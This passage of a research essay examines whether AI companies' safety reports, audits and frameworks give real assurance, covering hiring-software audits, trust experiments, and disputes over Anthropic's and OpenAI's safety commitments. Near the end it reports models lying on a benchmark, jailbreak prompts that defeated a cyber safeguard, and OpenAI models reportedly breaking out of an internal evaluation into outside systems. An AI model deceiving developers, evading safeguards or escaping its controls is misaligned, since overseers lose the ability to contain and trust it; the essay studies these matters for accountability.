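OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, while the Emirati company G42 drops from third to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. That help may have given G42 a better idea than other companies of what the assessors were looking for, but it doesn't show that they favoured G42.

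Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the AI Safety Index but slightly below it in the framework review. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each review covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments, whereas broader reviews also count published research and system cards. Neither score shows which company is safer.

The two reviews' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews are only partly independent. The Future of Life Institute's own experts gave its grades, but the institute based its safety framework indicators on SaferAI's and used evidence that SaferAI had collected.

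Those experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of an A and an F. Some indicators also have little to do with evidence. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

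Scoring can also reward long documents. Stelling and colleagues gave more credit for "substantial detail", so a company that describes its procedures at length has an advantage over one that follows the same procedures but writes less. They warn that companies may also make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. But length alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Microsoft wrote the longest Hiroshima report, six times the length of Anthropic's, but its safety framework scored only 18%.

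### Good reasons to withhold details

Publishing every question in a biological weapons test could show attackers which problems they need to solve. It would also make the test less useful, because the questions could end up in the training data of later models. Details of a cyber test might reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and a detailed public commitment may expose them to lawsuits if they break it.

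*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same conflict when companies work with outside testers. A company that cares most about security may share only a general account of its internal tests, while one that wants more accurate results may also share details of the software around its model. Sharing the hidden instructions a company gives its model can also help, because testers can then tell whether a model that didn't answer a dangerous question lacked the information or was following instructions.

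Security is a strong reason to keep test questions and dangerous answers from the public, but a weak reason to withhold many of the other facts in Kaur's template. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of independent tests, the type of grader or its error rate. The company in the invented system card could keep all 400 prompts secret and still disclose that they were 40 requests, each worded ten ways.

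## Does disclosure without technical depth give false assurance?

Critics often say that AI companies' reports give the public false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system than the evidence supports. This is true only if a report contains little evidence, people trust the system more because of the report, and the extra trust is unwarranted. Good evidence shows that disclosure is often thin. Reviewers found few test results in developers' safety reports, and public audits of hiring software have similar gaps. Experiments on whether thin disclosure increases trust have mixed results, and some are very small.

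A buyer who trusts a product because of a vague report has false assurance even if the product turns out to be safe, because the report gave her no good reason to think so. The same report doesn't mislead a buyer who notices the gaps and asks for the missing tests.

### How an inadequate audit can mislead

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Goodman and Trehu argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harms it should have reduced. They say an audit is reliable only if people know who conducted it, what part of the system it covered, what it was meant to establish and which standards the auditors applied.

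Goodman and Trehu give the example of a privacy assessment of Google. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment. Google's suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period. Some of those cases indicated that it had broken federal wiretapping laws. Goodman and Trehu explain that such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, whereas an audit applies somebody else's standards.

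Another example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and advertised an audit by a firm it had hired. Critics questioned the auditor's independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that the auditor's methods included reading HireVue's documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

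Even an audit with technical depth can be advertised misleadingly. The same paper describes a more technical audit of pymetrics, a rival of HireVue. The auditors examined the company's code, tested the software on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. Other researchers still objected when pymetrics advertised it as a "third-party audit", because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

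Goodman and Trehu's longest case, a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned, fits the idea of false assurance less well. The auditors' 89-page report of July 2020 and the headlines about it were harsh, so readers had little reason to feel reassured. The audit's weakness was that Facebook did not have to act on the findings, and said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

These cases show that companies advertise inadequate audits, but they don't show how many customers believed them. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* also argues that audits create a false sense that a problem is solved, again without measuring anyone's beliefs. It says Amazon kept a biased hiring tool in use after an internal audit, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues say Amazon abandoned it.

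### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence because it requires disclosure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or select job applicants have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the software. The law covers narrower systems than most of those discussed so far. Its audits require only simple statistics, so it shows how disclosure can fail even when measurement is fairly easy.

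The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

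For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. The law may not apply if a software score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and an interview for 60%, but it does if the weights are swapped. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

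Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports (2.3%) were below 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said many hiring tools fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

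Employers have a financial reason to withhold a low ratio. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 30 get a low ratio, and 25 of those 30 don't publish it. The public then sees 5 low ratios in 75 audits instead of 30 in 100, even if every published number is correct.

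*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 2.3%, which is a share of individual ratios rather than of audits. The reports in the 2024 study had about 30 ratios each, so a report could easily have one low ratio among many higher ones.

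### What the hiring audits left out

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most of them. They calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (known + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

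Here "known" is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, and "selected" is how many of them the software advanced. For example, the software might advance 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, a ratio of 0.9, while the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If those 100 were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.45. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.45.

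With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how often the published data can't rule out a low ratio, not how many tools discriminate.

Of the 44 reports that contained the 116 audits, 16% used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some of these generated the applicants' scores at random, and random scores can't show how the software treats anyone. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no information about its own hiring.

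The required statistic can also fail to measure disparities in who gets interviewed. For software that scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth, and two groups with equal shares above the median can have very unequal shares in the top tenth.

Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

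The city's own checks were also poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Public complaints were unlikely to make up for these weak checks, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department.

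The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its earlier review is still the clearest example of false assurance under this law, because officials accepted nearly all the documents they checked and a more careful reading found many possible faults. The example concerns whether the audits followed the rules, not whether the software was fair.

Job applicants probably got little assurance of any kind. The students often couldn't find an audit in the time allowed, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. Employers choosing software are more likely to read a vendor's audit, but neither study of the audits measured how much employers trusted it.

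### Official tools that include unsuitable methods

Governments and international bodies also publish questionnaires, frameworks and software to help organisations measure and reduce AI risks. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed such "AI governance tools" from several continents and warned that a tool can create "a false sense of confidence" if nobody checks whether it works.

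In a summary of *Risky Analysis*, Kaye (2024) writes that more than 38% of the 18 tools examined, which must mean seven, "mention, recommend, or incorporate" unsuitable measures. The count includes tools that only mention such a measure, so the share that recommend one could be smaller, although the figure is often taken to be that share.

One of the measures, the four-fifths rule, was written for American employment decisions, but programmers have turned it into code to check AI systems for fairness in other fields. Suppose a hospital's software offers a heart scan to 10% of men and 10% of women. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but if the men are twice as likely to need the scan, the software could still be missing many men who need one.

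Kaye also describes problems with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's decisions. Both approximate a complicated model with a simpler, linear one. For example, a medical model might rate both very low and very high blood pressure as dangerous. For a patient in the middle of the range, a linear approximation could be almost flat and suggest that blood pressure hardly matters, even though a large change in either direction would greatly raise the patient's risk score.

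Such methods can gain official support. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, the US Government Accountability Office cited IBM's AI Fairness 360 software as an example of guidance on ethical principles. Scholars had sharply criticised the research behind one of the software's algorithms, meant to remove unequal effects on different groups. The software contains other methods, so this criticism doesn't show that all of it is faulty. Kaye and Dixon's warning about false confidence is plausible, but they reviewed the tools, not their users' beliefs.

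### Do empty explanations increase trust?

A psychology experiment from the 1970s suggests that people sometimes respond to the form of an explanation more than its content. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. When she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new, 93% agreed.

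In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw explanations of how the app calculated its advice, and ten saw empty explanations, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

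| Result | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

This is close to a direct test of false assurance. The empty explanations contained no evidence that the app was good, so any trust they added was unwarranted. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm. But the groups were tiny, all the participants were Germans with a background in computing, and a bad lunch does little harm. If the empty explanations had no effect on the choice of salad, a split as uneven as 0 against 4 would still occur about 9% of the time.

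Two other experiments suggest that poor explanations can backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use software that classified images. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given plausible but bogus explanations appear to have followed the AI less often than those given none.

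The difference may arise because people could judge some explanations more easily than others. Someone looking at a picture can often see that an explanation makes no sense, and many people have their own opinion of a song, but users of the diet app couldn't see how it calculated calories. If so, thin disclosure is most likely to mislead readers who can't check it, which would include most readers of a report on biological weapons tests. None of the three experiments tested this idea directly.

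More technical detail doesn't always prevent false assurance. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which several thousand participants in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature of a flat, and others saw only its estimate. Seeing inside a simple model helped people predict its estimates, but it didn't make them follow the good ones more closely. It also made them worse at noticing large errors on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The details were accurate, so shallow disclosure doesn't explain the result. A developer that published every test result might still make the important one harder for readers to find.

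### Labels and trust seals

Most people will never read an audit, but they may see a label showing that a system passed one. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues studied such labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), through 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. However, respondents judged hypothetical uses of AI, and the study didn't compare labels backed by thorough audits with labels backed by careless ones. Whether the added trust is good or harmful depends on how reliable the label is.

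Website privacy seals show how a public assurance can mislead. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not, using automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less when she saw the seal.

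Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did not check applicants thoroughly, so bad sites could get the seal, and they needed it more than reputable sites did. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which counts against the objection that businesses with a seal may do more online and so have more chances for something to go wrong. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, did not show the same pattern, so certification itself was not the cause.

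This is strong evidence that a weak certificate can be worse than useless as a guide to quality, though Edelman did not measure how many visitors believed the seal. It does not show whether AI certificates attract the worst applicants. Leading AI developers are well known and face more scrutiny than an obscure website did, and in the reviews of safety frameworks and reports, the companies that disclosed the most also often scored well on other safety measures.

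### A public audit followed by lower error rates

The best evidence that disclosure can work comes from face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They published each company's error rates by sex and skin type, and the rates were by far the highest for darker-skinned women.

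Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
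| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released better versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, did worse on this group than any of the three. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming the companies made a difference. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test the researchers had used and could have worked specifically on the weakness it measured.

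In the audit, outsiders chose the test, applied it to every company, and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. Readers could compare error rates directly. New York's system lacks these features. An employer there can decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and auditors can use pooled or even random data. *Actionable Auditing* is therefore a strong argument for publishing real measurements, but it doesn't show that a report without them would have the same effect.

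Thin disclosure can be useful even if its immediate readers learn little. Gerchick and colleagues could expose missing data and random scores only because the law had made employers publish something. Wright and colleagues heard from one employer that had stopped using such software for New York jobs to comply with the law. It isn't clear whether applicants for those jobs were treated more fairly as a result, because nobody has to publish a bias audit of human recruiters.

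### Readers of safety reports on frontier AI

None of these studies measured false assurance among readers of safety reports on the most advanced AI models. Their participants judged diets, pictures, songs, flats and imagined products, so the results can't show how a regulator or business customer responds to a system card. Such readers may be more sceptical than users of a diet app, and they can ask the developer questions, but the claims they judge may also be much harder to check.

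Many people will hear about a report only through the news, which can make them more confident than the report justifies. Gerchick and colleagues note that when Local Law 144 took effect, some journalists wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist. The law did not require this, since an employer could post a very low impact ratio and still comply.

Researchers could test this directly with three groups. The first would get the vague system card from the earlier example, with its 400 clean tests, the second would get a card that also disclosed the repeated wordings, and the third would get no card. Everyone would then estimate the model's highest plausible rate of harmful answers. If the 400 tests were equivalent to only about 73 independent ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 4%. Readers of the vague card who felt sure that the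 rate was below 1% would have false assurance, and the researchers could measure how much less common it was in the second group.

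## Is the gap between claim and evidence washing or an immature science?

A safety report can give readers false assurance whatever the company intended. The reason still matters because it determines the remedy. Fines may deter a company from misleading people on purpose, but they won't produce a reliable test where none exists. A company that claims more than its evidence supports may be managing its image, its written procedures may no longer match what staff do, or it may be reporting honestly in a field that lacks good tools. All three can be true of one company, since testers, managers and marketing staff may contribute to the same report.

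### Image-making as a strategy

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, define "machinewashing" as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI. They derive the idea from the work of greenwashing researchers, who usually assume that companies act deliberately and gain at society's expense. In their account, a company can machinewash through words, images, omissions, the AI system itself, or symbolic actions such as covert lobbying against stricter rules.

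The New York Times reported from the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos that business leaders praised "human-centered AI" in public but privately told consultants and investors that they were racing to automate their workforces. This contrast is good evidence of intent, but outsiders seldom hear such private conversations.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, therefore judge companies by behaviour alone. They define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later after criticism of its membership. Its unpaid members would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's developers could ignore. By this definition, a company can be ethics washing even if every council member is sincere. That makes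 the charge easier to establish but also weaker, because it no longer implies dishonesty.

### Procedures that drift away from practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) how an organisation's claims can diverge from its practice without anyone planning to deceive. Organisations adopt procedures to look legitimate to outsiders, whether or not the procedures improve the work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, managers loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

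Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't check complex work directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Audits can then become rituals that reassure people, and organisations learn to produce the records auditors want.

Suppose an AI company's framework requires a safety committee to approve every release. At first the committee spends four weeks on each model. Later the company releases models more often, and the committee has two days for each, so it reads a summary and signs. The company can still truthfully say that a safety committee approves every release, and an auditor will find all the signatures.

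Biddle and colleagues offer a way to detect such an office. They argue that an office has power within an organisation if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace and is central to other departments' work. Closing an office with that power would cause significant disruption. The company in the example would lose only a signature if it closed its committee.

### Why a cheap document can't identify a careful company

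The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see her education. Spence showed that education can separate strong applicants from weak ones even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided that weak applicants find it more costly to obtain. Applied to AI companies, a signal separates the careful from the careless if:

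cost to a careful company < benefit of looking careful < cost to a careless company

Suppose 30 of 100 companies are careful, and looking careful is worth $10 million to each company. Any of them can write a convincing safety framework for $1 million. All 100 will publish one, so a customer who sees a framework still has only a 30% chance of dealing with a careful company.

A promise can separate them if breaking it is expensive. Suppose careful companies have a 5% chance of breaking their framework and careless ones a 60% chance. After the cost of writing, each gains $9 million from looking careful. A penalty deters only the careless if:

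5% × penalty < $9 million < 60% × penalty

The penalty therefore has to be between $15 million and $180 million. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, the range doubles to between $30 million and $360 million.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the law's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Even if discovery were certain, one such fine would reduce the careless company's expected gain only from $9 million to $8.4 million. Damage to its reputation could cost much more, but only if customers hear about the breach and agree that it was a breach.

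Outside testing may be a better signal, because a careless company has more to fear from the results. If 27 of the 30 careful companies accepted testing and 21 of the 70 careless ones did, a company that accepted would have a 56% chance of being careful. But this works only if carelessness is what makes companies reluctant to be tested. If they are reluctant because testing is expensive, a careful start-up may be unable to afford it while a large, careless company can.

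### The case for early frameworks

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against dismissing all ethics work as washing. She agreed that companies use ethics as a façade. But she argued that critics who reduce ethics to advisory boards and public relations repeat the companies' mistake of treating it only as a tool, and that these critics need moral reasoning to explain what the companies are doing wrong. Her argument concerns moral philosophy, but a similar one applies to safety frameworks, because a critic who calls every framework worthless gives up a standard for judging the company that wrote it.

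Even a weak framework can contain promises that outsiders can check. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that excuse because xAI had published a specific limit.

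Frameworks can also change what companies do. Anthropic (2026) says its own framework led it to develop filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023. This is a company's account of its own success, but lawmakers in California and New York later required such documents.

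Defenders also argue that admitting uncertainty is the opposite of washing, because washing hides the weakness of the evidence. This argument is persuasive when the admission affects what the company claims or does. A company that admits on page 29 of a report that its test is unreliable, then advertises the model as safe, can still mislead most of its readers.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

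Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company used similar language when it announced the policy in 2023, writing that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind (quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*).

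According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy made an exception to the promise, allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

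Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, replaced the general promise to pause with narrower promises about models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed to make a strong case for the model's safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Some stronger safeguards, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

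Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also blames the state of testing, saying that with saturated biology tests and slow laboratory trials, it could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. It says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

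Critics object more to what Anthropic had led people to believe than to the reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and quotes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

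Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, also objects to how Anthropic complied with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, and the law makes that document binding rather than the detailed policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the detailed policy focused on the most important catastrophic risks and handle legal duties elsewhere.

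Immature testing explains only part of the change. It left Anthropic unable to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, but a company in doubt could still pause. Anthropic admits that competition is why it no longer promises to. The charge of washing therefore fits the earlier years better than the new version, because staff back then described the promise as if it had no exception, when it did. There is no public proof that they meant to mislead anyone.

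The old policy also gave staff a reason to understate what models could do. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, on "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since any other finding could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a rule that penalizes an honest finding so heavily can encourage the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Anthropic narrowed the gap by revising its promise instead of meeting it.

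Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive on closer study. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value its new reports on overall risk, which also cover some internal models. But they say Anthropic could have made other demanding promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for more capable models. They also note that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Publishing a report that admits high risk while going ahead demands much less of the company.

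### OpenAI and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the required protections against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, California's AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

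The dispute is over one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability, and listed no other condition. In the risks column, it wrote that such a model could escape the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI takes that phrase to mean that the safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, while the Midas Project says the safeguards apply to any model with High cyber ability.

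The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. Another table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the line about cybersecurity would largely repeat that rule. But that table also makes OpenAI's account of its intentions plausible, because it shows that the company was worried about autonomy combined with other abilities.

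In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", said it had only recently realised this, and promised to clarify it. It reported no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, but conceded that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as a coding benchmark. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. The card also reports that American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes a confident denial of long-range autonomy harder to support, although making progress on such tasks isn't the same as running an attack unaided.

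OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it and added safeguards. It had no good test for long-range autonomy either, but assumed the model lacked it. Had it been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach. No authority has publicly settled whether there was one. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

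The lack of a test for autonomy is a sign of immature science, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI clarified its wording only when it released a model that triggered the rule. Decoupling explains the timing better. OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025 and says it noticed the problem with the wording about ten months later, which suggests that few people were using the rule to plan their work. A charge of deliberate washing would need evidence that OpenAI understood the requirement earlier and ignored it.

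### Tests an outsider can apply

Outsiders can seldom prove intent, but each explanation predicts different behaviour.

| What to check | Image-making | Decoupling | Immature science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Missing or hard to find | In technical documents, but ignored in decisions | Next to the main claim |
| Claims matched to evidence | Doubtful cases favour the company | Claims describe procedures instead of results | Doubtful cases go both ways |
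| Costly commitments | Promises that are cheap to keep or easy to drop | Firm promises without the staff to keep them | Firm promises about whatever the company can measure |
| Outside checks | The company controls access and publication | Reviewers check paperwork | Reviewers check results and can publish criticism |
| Correction after failure | New wording | More procedures | Better tests or safeguards |

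No single test is decisive, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. OpenAI stated many limits in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It disclosed that hired testers had found six prompts that reliably defeated one of its main cyber safeguards, and that the safeguard had missed 132 harmful cases in another exercise. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish this.

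OpenAI's conclusion was harder to reconcile with that evidence. It judged the remaining risk acceptable mainly because such prompts would be difficult to discover and it would still monitor the people who found them. The hired testers had needed about 229 hours for each of the six. But the UK AI Security Institute built its own in about ten hours, and with up to 200 tries it worked on about 78% of a set of harmful requests. The institute's staff are experts and the two exercises differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a skilled attacker might need much less time than the hired testers did.

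A company can also reveal bias by repeatedly resolving doubtful cases in its own favour. If an unbiased company were equally likely to decide either way, eight independent decisions would all go in its favour only 0.4% of the time (0.5^8). The public record is mixed. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model needed them. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026, but resolved its doubt about autonomy in its own favour. Three decisions are far too few for a statistical conclusion, and companies may make many others that outsiders never see.

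The strength of a commitment or outside check depends on who can waive it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether both conditions apply. Once a review begins, however, the terms are demanding. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they may publish criticism of the company. Anthropic can also revise the policy, which had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable in a young field, but outsiders have to compare versions to see whether a promise became stronger or weaker.

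In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into outside systems. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the head of the Midas Project and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The incident shows that the disputed rule addressed a real danger, a model getting past the company's technical controls, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because these were later models.

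In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, tightened its controls and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was a costly correction. Outsiders will have to compare the new rules with the old to judge the rewrite. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the new version lets development continue in the same circumstances without stronger protection, OpenAI will mainly have corrected the document, with less change to its practice.

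## Which audits, access rights and laws could give assurance technical depth?

Anyone can compare OpenAI's old safety framework with its new one and see which promises changed. To find out whether staff keep those promises, an outsider needs access to the models, the company's records and the people who do the work. Some auditors get much more of this access than others. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices, but the companies chose the assessors and negotiated the terms.

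### What each depth of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several types of auditor access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a model and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also retrain the model and inspect its internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the signals that pass through it as it works on an answer. Grey-box access gives the auditor some of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

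The table shows what an assessor could do if a company claimed that its model doesn't help novices make biological weapons.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
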